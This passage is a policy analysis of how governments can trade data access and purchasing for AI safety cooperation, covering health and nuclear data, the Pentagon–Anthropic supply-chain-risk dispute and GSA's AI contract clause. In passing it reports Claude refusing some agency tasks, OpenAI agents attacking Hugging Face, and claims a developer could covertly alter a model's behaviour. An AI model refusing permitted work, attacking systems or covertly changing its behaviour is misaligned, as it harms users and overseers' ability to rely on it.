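The best example is the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection and that Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The archive's managers put the cost of determining one structure at about $100,000. At that price, replacing the roughly 170,000 structures available when DeepMind built the second version of AlphaFold would cost $17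 billion. Laboratories around the world took half a century to produce them.

The archive was necessary for AlphaFold, but it doesn't explain all of its success. DeepMind's first version drew on the same archive and scored about 59 out of 100 on the hardest proteins in a 2018 contest. The second version scored about 87 two years later, mainly because of a better design. Extra data also had diminishing returns. OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold, did nearly as well early in training on 10,000 protein chains, about 7.6% of the usual number, as it did on the full set. A government may therefore be able to provide most of the benefit with a small, well-chosen sample, and a developer that already has such a sample may not agree to much in return for the rest.

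The evidence is less favourable for general-purpose models. In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial information company, trained a language model on about 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of financial text, much of it from its own archives. OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special access to those archives, soon beat it on most of the financial tests that researchers gave to both. GPT-4 was far larger, so the comparison suggests that a developer with enough computing power can do without many private text collections, though it doesn't show that the archives were useless. Measurements that nobody has written about, such as the output of a fusion experiment, are harder to do without.

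We can't tell from the Energy Department's claims how much access to the data is worth. Grisham's figure of 10 to 100 times faster results in priority fields is a goal for the whole platform, including its computers and robotic laboratories, not for the data alone.

In the 30-day delay example, a developer loses 0.83% of a year's revenue, so a dataset that raised its revenue by 1% for one year would cover the loss, whether the company earned $50 million or $65 billion. Unlike a fixed grant of computing time, a dataset can therefore keep its value relative to revenue as a company grows. But a health dataset is much more likely to add 1% to a medical start-up's revenue than to the revenue of a company that sells coding assistants to the whole economy.

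### Health and administrative records

Britain has considered using data as a bargaining tool. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote in January 2025, recommended offering computing time and access to proprietary datasets to attract researchers and start-ups to the country. The data would come partly through the National Data Library, a planned service to connect public bodies' datasets and make them easier to use. In April 2025 the government and the Wellcome charity promised up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service, a single place to apply for access to NHS records. The government wanted investment and medical research in return, and neither plan made access conditional on safety testing of a company's models.

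Researchers generally can't take such records away. They analyse them in a secure data environment, a controlled computer system open to approved users. OpenSAFELY, a British system for studying general practitioners' records, goes furthest in restricting access, because researchers never see the real records. They write a program and test it on invented patients, and the system then runs it on the real records. Staff remove any figure so small that it might identify someone, and only the checked tables can leave the system.

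This works for statistics because a person can check a table with 200 cells. A reviewer can't inspect a model's weights, of which there may be 7 billion, and tell whether it has memorised a patient's history. In 2020 researchers extracted memorised names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by prompting it and checking what it produced. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Its weights may therefore count as personal data and have to stay where the records are.

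A developer could add noise during training so that no single patient's data noticeably affects the model, a method called differential privacy, but this usually makes the model less accurate. Or it could leave the trained model inside the environment and serve approved users there. That might suit a hospital tool, but would be of little use to a company with hundreds of millions of customers elsewhere. Secure environments also tend to have few accelerators, and a frontier developer would worry about the security of its weights there, as it would on a public supercomputer.

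Researchers at University College London and King's College London adapted an open model from Meta to build Foresight, which predicts a patient's next medical event. They trained it inside NHS England's secure environment on de-identified records of about 57 million people. Neither the records nor the model left that environment, but in 2025 doctors' representatives complained that nobody had consulted them about this use of data collected for Covid-19 research. NHS England paused the project. If an academic team working entirely within the system can lose its access, a company would have to value similar access much lower to allow for the same risk.

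The EU's scheme has firmer legal foundations. The European Health Data Space regulation came into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on research and other secondary uses apply from March 2029. A company will apply to a national access body for a permit, which can cover training, testing and evaluating AI systems in health. It must work in a secure environment and may download only non-personal data. It must publish its results within 18 months of finishing, and it may not use the data for advertising or to set someone's insurance terms.

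These restrictions hurt testing much less than training. A developer can bring a finished medical model into the environment, run it on records it has never seen, and take away a table of its error rate for each group of patients, which is small enough for staff to check. Developers have reason to want this, because a model can score well on a public test if the questions were in its training data, and testing on hidden records avoids this problem. A government that wants information about risks could offer free testing on such records to any developer that agrees to share the error rates.

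### Classified knowledge about weapons

A developer can benefit from some government knowledge only while it belongs to a safety programme. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment anyone creates it, so a company can't freely write its own detailed test of whether a model could help build a bomb. It also wouldn't know the right answers, because the people who know them aren't allowed to share them, even with an employer.

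The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, can test the model itself. It has tested Anthropic's models since 2024, and CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, cites the arrangement as a working partnership. Specialists with security clearance question the model, judge its answers against what they know, and tell the company their conclusions without revealing the secrets behind them.

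In August 2025 the NNSA and Anthropic described a further step, in which the NNSA turned some of its knowledge into a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's engineers. The engineers used the list to build a classifier that separates dangerous nuclear conversations from ordinary ones about power stations or medicine. In a test on a few hundred invented prompts, the classifier caught about 95% of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

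That test was too small to show how the classifier would perform in daily use. If 150 of the prompts were harmless, flagging none of them would still be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%. At that rate, among 100 million conversations, of which perhaps 100 were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 and could wrongly flag 2 million. Anthropic found false alarms after it deployed the classifier, when news from the Middle East prompted users to discuss nuclear weapons, and it added a second stage that looks at conversations together. Even so, a company without the NNSA's list would have had to guess how to separate dangerous conversations from harmless ones.

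In the participation condition, this knowledge affects *pL* more than *R*. Anthropic can't sell it or train a better product on it, though it can use it to lower the chance that its model contributes to a disaster and to show officials that specialists have checked the model. The second benefit has limits, since in the June 2026 suspension the government restricted a model that had undergone joint testing. But a developer that leaves the programme loses the benefit immediately, and it can't keep using old verdicts because each new model needs a new test.

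Heidy Khlaif, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that if Anthropic never trained its model on sensitive nuclear material, the model may do badly in the tests simply because it lacks the information. The results would then be little evidence of whether the safeguards would hold in a model that had it. This is a good reason to repeat the tests as models get better at working things out from public sources. She also objects to giving largely unregulated companies access to such sensitive knowledge, which is a reason to prefer giving companies verdicts rather than data wherever a verdict is enough.

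Other agencies could make similar offers. CSET recommends that CAISI and the national laboratories continue to use classified datasets to test for chemical and biological risks, which they do under a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments. It also wants intelligence agencies to tell developers more about who is trying to steal their model weights. Sharing some of that intelligence would expose its sources, but agencies can still pass on lessons from protecting their own buildings and networks. Such help is probably the cheapest attractive offer a government can make, since it already has the knowledge and wants the weights protected anyway.

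Strict exclusivity would be a mistake here. Anthropic planned to share its approach to the nuclear classifier through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. That gives rivals less reason to go to the NNSA, but models from developers that stay out can be just as dangerous. The government can share the warning signs widely and still reserve full testing for developers that hand over their models, since it needs the models to test them.

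### What limits access as a reward

Many governments have promised to publish their data. A 2019 US law requires federal agencies to make data open by default, with exceptions for security and privacy. In its sample agreements, the department asks funded teams to justify any departure from open-source licences. The EU's Data Governance Act generally forbids public bodies to give anyone exclusive use of protected data, with an exception of up to 12 months for a service in the public interest.

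Early access to a dataset is easier to defend than permanent exclusive access. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data from 500,000 volunteers, let four drug companies use the volunteers' genome sequences for nine months before other researchers. The companies had together contributed £100 million towards the sequencing. That money helped create the data as well as secure early access, so we can't tell what the nine months alone were worth, but large firms did accept a short period of exclusive use followed by open access. A developer that shared incident reports could get early access to a new laboratory dataset on similar terms.

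Competition law favours conditions that any company can meet. If a European government gave a few named developers valuable data below the market price, rivals could complain of illegal state aid. The Data Governance Act also requires conditions on reuse to be transparent, proportionate and non-discriminatory. Admitting every developer that accepts outside testing is therefore safer than admitting a list of chosen national companies, provided that start-ups can afford the testing. Giving special rights to frontier developers would be awkward even in the United States, where the Genesis consortium had 41 outside members in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

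Health data carry a further restriction, because patients have rights and opinions about how their records are used. Patients will be able to opt out of secondary use under the EU scheme. In Britain, more than a million people opted out of sharing their records in one month in 2021, after the NHS announced a new collection of general practitioners' data, and the government postponed the collection. In 2017 the privacy regulator found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app. A government that used patients' records to reward companies for safety work would risk more opt-outs over a problem patients did not cause, and each opt-out makes the data less complete for doctors and researchers too.

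Withdrawing access is the hardest problem for a government that wants to use data as leverage. It can switch off computing time the day a developer stops reporting incidents, but a model that has learned from a dataset keeps what it learned. The only reliable way to remove one dataset's influence from a large model is to train it again without that data. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete whole models, including, in 2021, the facial recognition algorithms that the photo app Everalbum had trained on its users' pictures. Officials would find it much harder to order the deletion of a frontier model that millions of people and several government departments use.

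The Energy Department's sample agreement addresses this only through contract terms. A company's licence to use the laboratory's existing data ends with the project, and the parties must record which datasets they used. A laboratory could use those records to prove a breach involving a model trained in the project, but it would struggle to prove that a company had secretly used the same data elsewhere. Data that stay in a secure environment don't raise this problem, and neither do the NNSA's verdicts. If a developer can copy the data, the government has to get the safety information it wants before handing the data over, or release the data in instalments.

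## How much does a frontier developer gain or lose as a government supplier?

A government can stop buying from a developer far more easily than it can take back a dataset that a model has already been trained on. But threatening to stop works only if the developer cares about losing the sales, and federal agencies buy very little directly from the largest American developers.

### Direct revenue from federal deals

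Civilian agencies got their first frontier AI services almost free. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) announced government-wide offers under its OneGov purchasing programme. OpenAI charged each agency $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, Anthropic charged the same for Claude, and Google charged 47 cents for Gemini. In September, xAI offered 18 months of Grok for 42 cents. If 400 agencies had accepted all four offers, the companies would have collected less than $1,200 in total.

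The companies gave away much more than that. Suppose 500,000 federal employees used one of these services and an agency would otherwise have paid $25 a month per user, though both figures are guesses. The developer would forgo $150 million a year in sales. Providing the service would cost it only about $22 million at Anthropic's ratio of serving costs to revenue. A developer can still think the offer worthwhile, because employees get used to its product and the agency may later pay the full price.

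In June 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes, and in July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements with the same ceiling. The government can spend far less than the ceiling. When the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, it committed about $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling.

| Developer | Revenue used for comparison | $200 million as a share of it |
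|---|---|---|
| xAI | about $0.5 billion, expected for 2025 | 40% |
| Anthropic | $4.59 billion, 2025 | 4.4% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion, run rate in June 2025 | 2% |
| Anthropic | $67.8 billion, run rate in the third quarter of 2026 | 0.3% |
| Google | $350 billion, its parent Alphabet's revenue in 2024 | 0.06% |

These figures vary in reliability. Anthropic's 2025 revenue, reported in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), is more reliable than its 2026 run rate because auditors must check the annual accounts in an American listing prospectus but usually not the quarterly ones. OpenAI announced its own figure without a public outside audit. The xAI figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

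The shares are also upper limits. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so even full spending would have averaged $100 million a year. A company with the $65 billion run rate in the earlier delay example takes in $200 million in a little over a day, and a 30-day delay would cost it nearly three times that amount. A contract of this size could not cover a frontier developer's losses in late 2026 from joining a safety programme that delayed its releases, though it might have covered xAI's in 2025.

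Later deals gave some companies access to classified networks. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, and in May the Pentagon named seven companies whose AI it would deploy on these networks. One such agreement would need to bring in $650 million a year to reach 1% of a $65 billion run rate.

Anthropic has disclosed that government agency contracts provide less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That would be less than $46 million based on 2025 revenue, or less than about $350 million based on revenue for the 12 months to September 2026. By contrast, SpaceX, which now includes xAI, told investors that strong relationships with US agencies were critical to its business. A purchasing rule that favoured safety disclosure would therefore give SpaceX a stronger reason to comply than it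 would give Anthropic, although most of SpaceX's government work has nothing to do with language models.

### Clearances, contractors and influence

A developer that sells to the government gains security approvals that rivals need time to match. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025, Claude was authorised for the most sensitive unclassified work under FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services. Other agencies can reuse a FedRAMP approval instead of repeating the whole assessment. Security clearance can also help with safety work, since a company with cleared staff and premises can discuss classified test results.

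These approvals probably also help persuade banks, hospitals and other cautious customers to buy, though it is hard to say how much. A bank has its own rules to follow and can't simply rely on the Pentagon's judgement.

Contractors matter more than direct government sales because their spending can be much larger and can disappear if the government tells them to stop. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, mostly through other companies' platforms. Many defence contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government or use it to write those products' software.

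Suppliers may also hope to influence how governments use their models. For about two years, Anthropic's defence customers accepted a usage policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the Pentagon decided it no longer wanted any such limits, the contract gave Anthropic little protection.

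### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (a post formerly called secretary of defence), ordered officials to put a similar term into every contract for AI services.

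Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In emails to Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude could not yet control lethal weapons reliably enough. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

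The two sides were still exchanging draft contract language when Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He set a deadline of 5 pm on 27 February. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

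Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

Read literally, Hegseth's announcement covered much more than military work. Amazon and Google sell services to the Pentagon and also supply Anthropic with computing power, so Anthropic could have lost access to it.

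Agencies acted within days. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off or began removing Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, issued stop-work orders to the company. It is unclear from the court's account whether the orders interrupted the joint safety testing.

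On 3 March, Hegseth formally signed the designation. The next morning Michael, whose memorandum justified it, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
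| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Result in 2026 | Unlawful (27 August) | Upheld 2–1 (25 September) |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the President's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. Fortune (2026) reported that she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. In August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk.

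Her ruling doesn't oblige anyone to buy Claude. MeriTalk reported that it also covered final decisions by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but that the Pentagon may still lawfully choose another supplier.

The Washington court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) identifies as the basis for that case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

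In September the same panel upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority decided the 2018 law did not require proof of malice and rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the May hearing, dissented (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

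The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. It is hard to call an American company with a security clearance an adversary, but much easier to say that someone could manipulate the software. The courts also disagreed about the facts and the government's motives.

### Is a supplier with red lines a security risk?

The government's best argument is that a commander who depends on an AI system needs to know it will work for any lawful order. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its restrictions. Few armed forces would accept such a condition from a company that makes their radars or radios.

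The restrictions also affect other suppliers. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts Michael's complaint on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, work that many military contractors do. If a contractor builds Claude into a system, the restrictions affect the Pentagon even if it never buys Claude itself. This is a reasonable answer to Lin's suggestion that the Pentagon could stop using the model. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that the supplier of a critical system should keep control over lawful military uses.

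Trust is a further problem because nobody can fully inspect a large model. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The government's lawyers argued that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivery to reflect the company's moral views.

According to Anthropic's evidence, its usage policy for the military was only a contractual promise that it had no technical means to enforce. Once the Pentagon installed a model, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A newer version had to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each version before approving it. By the time Lin ruled, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

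If every model is a black box, opacity is no reason to exclude only one developer. The government therefore had to rely on its claim about Anthropic's motive, and the government's own behaviour undermined that claim. Hegseth had threatened to force the company to keep supplying a product he would otherwise call a danger. Michael was trying to close a deal after he signed his memorandum. In April, officials discussed using Claude Mythos Preview for cyber defence, and the National Security Agency reportedly began deploying it.

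The appeals court still thought the risk was sufficient. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send an updated one, and that Claude had refused some tasks from agencies, though Anthropic later resolved those cases. Lin described one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff used the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version, and she found no sign of malice.

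The Pentagon had a strong case for choosing a supplier without these restrictions, and a decent one for keeping Claude out of weapons systems that other companies build. Neither justified Hegseth's announced ban on contractors using Claude for unrelated work, and Lin found that section 3252 gave him no authority to impose it.

### What the exclusion cost

Anthropic told Lin's court that if the full ban took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The company made these estimates itself and had reason to present the harm as severe.

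The lowest reading of that claim, $2 billion, is ten times the whole Pentagon ceiling and 20 times the average yearly amount. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, with less than $0.5 billion coming from government agencies. At least three-quarters of a $2 billion loss would therefore have to come from private customers.

The dispute did some real damage early on. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched from Anthropic's model to a competitor's to serve the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute. More than 100 enterprise customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. Trade associations representing government contractors told the court that their members had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that they feared similar treatment without warning.

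Anthropic grew so fast that any loss from the ban is hard to see in its results. Its third-quarter revenue was more than three times its first-quarter revenue. The number of customers that spent at least $100,000 in the previous 12 months rose from about 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 a year later, Financial Express reported. A company short of computing capacity can also sell other customers the capacity that a departing contractor had used, which reduces the net loss. But Lin's injunction blocked most of the ban after March, so the year's results are weak evidence of what the full ban would have done.

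Anthropic gave investors similar warnings in October. It expected some customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or ask for extra contractual protection, and thought its reputation could suffer whoever won in court, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The next morning the shares lost much of that gain. Michael was on television repeating that Anthropic was a risk, but shares often fall after a first-day jump, so we can't tell how much his remarks contributed.

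The risk of exclusion lowers the value of becoming a supplier. Suppose a contract brings in $100 million a year and exclusion would cost $2 billion. A 5% yearly chance of exclusion would then mean an expected loss of $100 million a year, equal to the contract's entire revenue before costs. As with safety programmes, only the added risk counts, because a government could also exclude a developer that had never sold it anything. Even so, Anthropic's dispute began as a negotiation over a government platform, and a company that wasn't selling to the Pentagon would have had much less to disagree with it about.

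Most developers will still want the work. They may expect to accept whatever terms the Pentagon sets, which makes their chance of exclusion small. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

### Permissive use and safety cooperation

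The government punished Anthropic for refusing to remove restrictions on how customers could use its model. It didn't ask the company to share test results or incident reports, and Anthropic was already sharing some of each. The case shows how much a government can threaten through purchasing, but it gives little direct evidence of how developers would respond to a purchasing rule that required safety cooperation.

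Many developers would probably find such a rule easier to accept. Anthropic said that dropping its two restrictions would contradict its founding purpose, but it had volunteered for testing. Its legal form may also matter. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a wider purpose, in its case developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. A company with such a duty can more easily turn down money on principle. Other developers might also refuse a condition they thought wrong, but we can't infer how many from Anthropic's refusal.

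Safety cooperation continued during the purchasing dispute. Amodei signed the White House Accord four days after the appeals court upheld the designation. A developer deciding whether to join a safety programme can't assume that cooperating with one department will help it with another.

The case also affects *p*, the chance in the participation condition that disclosure leads to a loss. Amodei told a customer what his model couldn't safely do, which is the kind of information safety programmes are meant to collect. Michael's memorandum cited Anthropic's hostility in the press and an executive's question about Claude's use in a military operation. If Lin was right that the government acted because of the company's public criticism, a developer can be frank in private but needs to be careful in public. If the appeals court was right, the refusal itself was enough and talking about a model's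 limits adds little risk, though a cautious company will probably prepare for both possibilities.

Michael, who is now building the government's incident-reporting system for developers, said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. A developer may wonder whether the officials who receive its incident reports will also help decide if it can sell to the military.

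Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Adevărul reported that the company argues the panel stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Appeals courts rarely grant such requests. Unless the court has since agreed, Anthropic remains barred from defence contracts in December 2026, and contractors that use Claude in that work risk breaching their own agreements. Civilian agencies may buy from the company again but are not required to.

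## Do current government purchasing rules reward disclosure?

Civilian agencies buy many of their AI services through GSA, whose standard contract clause for large language models, 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause requires suppliers to report certain incidents and model changes. Hiding one of these breaches the contract, but suppliers get no credit for disclosing more than the clause requires.

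A government buyer can ask for safety information in three ways. It can accept bids only from companies that provide the information, such as test results. It can award points for the information when it compares bids. Or it can use the contract to require the winner to report problems during the work.

An entry condition gives a developer no reason to exceed the minimum, because a thorough test report and a barely adequate one both qualify. A duty to disclose that starts after the contract is awarded comes too late to affect who wins. Awarding points for disclosure when scoring bids can make suppliers compete to disclose. Suppose a buyer gives 40 points for price, scored as 40 × the lowest bid ÷ the supplier's own bid, and 5 points for sharing safety test results. If a rival that doesn't share its results bids $9 million and the two are equal on everything else, a supplier that does share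 can bid up to about $10.29 million without falling behind, so the 5 points are worth up to about $1.29 million to it. The points encourage disclosure only if the buyer awards them regardless of what the results show. If scorers mark down a company whose tests found a dangerous ability, the company does better by not testing.

GSA's clause belongs to the third type. Contracting officers insert the same text into every contract it covers, so it can't help one bidder beat another.

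### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA released the first draft of its proposed clause on 6 March 2026 with an update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Three days earlier, the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the draft addressed some of the same issues. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have let the government use a supplier's system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing work because of the supplier's own "discretionary policies".

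That term would have discouraged candour, because a developer that told an agency which lawful requests its model declined, and why, might have been admitting a breach. The draft also stated that the term didn't require a supplier to retrain a model or alter its weights, which left unclear what a developer should do about refusals that come from training rather than a separate filter.

Industry criticised the draft's breadth, including a ban on AI components that non-American entities made or controlled. GSA published a second version on 17 June and took comments until 3 August (GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026)). This version dropped the ban and the sweeping licence. It also exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and required the government to give suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a breach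 before terminating a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The chance to fix a breach is the most useful of these protections for a supplier that reports its own mistakes.

The second round of comments dealt mostly with scope, ownership and open models. PSC (2026), a trade association for government service contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but considered some duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted the clause to cover only LLM developers, because companies that only provide a service using someone else's model would probably be unable to comply. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns,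 comments show*).

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Any contract in which an LLM would process government data | Purchases in which the LLM is a material feature and government data go directly into it or come out of it |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | No outright ban | Suppliers must maximise the use of systems developed, managed and run in the United States |
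| Bias | "Commercial efforts" to be truthful, neutral and nonpartisan | Detailed duties to the same effect | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity |
| Security incidents to report | Any confirmed or suspected incident | Any that affects a contractor handling government data | Those that affect the contract's LLM and may affect government data |
| Suspension of the model | Until the supplier resolves performance issues | Until the supplier resolves performance issues | At any time |

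Most of the changes helped suppliers, and Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, noted that some industry groups had asked for them. The suspension term, however, became less favourable to suppliers, because it no longer ties a suspension to a performance problem or ends it when the supplier has fixed the problem. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some of the earlier critics were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

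The clause may change again. GSA issued it as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its own regulations that lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. Formal rulemaking will include another round of public comments. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

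### What suppliers must report

The final clause sets a separate deadline for each kind of event. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists most of these deadlines, and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) includes the seven-day notice.

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The supplier adds or replaces an LLM | 30 calendar days before the change |
| The model's provider retires it | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
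| A material change weakens safeguards, increases bias or degrades performance | 7 calendar days |
| A security incident may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |
| The supplier materially violates the clause | 72 hours after it has "actual knowledge" |

The supplier reports security incidents on a form to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency, and must keep the evidence for 90 days.

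These duties protect the government as a customer, and they would not cover much of what safety programmes want to know. The clause would have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face only if the agents had been using a model that also served an agency and had put that agency's data at risk. It would also not require a developer to report an internal test showing that its model could help someone make a pathogen, because such a test involves no attack and no change to the model.

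The flaw that Amazon's researchers found in Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 is a harder case. The model already had the flaw at release, so no "change" triggered the seven-day notice. Anthropic's repair was a change, and its new filter interrupted more harmless coding work, which an agency could reasonably call degraded performance. A supplier in that position might therefore have to report the repair but not the flaw. Much depends on how contracting officers interpret "material", and a sensible supplier would report both.

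The 72-hour duty to report violations also has a weakness, because the deadline starts only when the supplier has actual knowledge of a violation. A company that never investigates its own compliance may therefore never have to report one. The clause only partly counteracts this, by requiring best efforts to check subcontractors and allowing a contracting officer to ask for evidence of those efforts.

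MeriTalk reported that suppliers must also disclose whether anyone has modified the LLM at a foreign government's request or to comply with its requirements. The aim is presumably to reveal censorship or back doors. On a broad reading, however, a developer that tightened a safeguard because UK AISI asked for it would have to tell its American customers. Disclosure alone is a small burden, and American officials work closely with UK AISI, but the same requirement would cover both a British safety fix and a change that Beijing demanded.

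One duty gives agencies information about how models behave in use. When an LLM works through intermediate steps, such as searching for documents or using other software, the system must give the agency a summary of the steps it recorded. The clause doesn't require the system to explain the model's internal reasoning. An agency could use these summaries to notice when a model does something nobody asked it to do, and developers could provide them without revealing much to rivals.

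### Who has to report

The clause binds the company that signs the contract, which is often a reseller, a cloud provider or a consultancy that builds a product on someone else's model. That company must pass the relevant duties on to subcontractors that work on the design, development, deployment or operation of the AI system, but only if they handle government data. The June draft had instead assigned duties to four roles, including the model's developer. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued in the summer that obligations "should follow the data, not the model’s authorship", Will reported, and GSA largely adopted that approach.

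This makes sense for protecting data, because a developer that licenses its weights to a cloud company and never sees a prompt can't leak the prompt. But the developer knows more than the reseller about the model's dangerous capabilities. It has run the tests and knows which jailbreaks work, while the reseller probably has only the public documentation. Under the final clause, a frontier developer that keeps away from government data may have no reporting duties. Legal 500 advises contractors to write information-sharing duties into their supplier agreements, but a small reseller has little power to make OpenAI or Google accept them.

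### Testing, suspension and the ban on training

The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM" for safety, bias, truthfulness and other factors of its choosing. The March draft used almost the same words but gave more detail. It allowed the government to test the system "as deployed and configured for government users" with its own benchmarks, and required the supplier to provide the tools for running them. The government didn't have to share the results with the supplier and could keep its methods secret.

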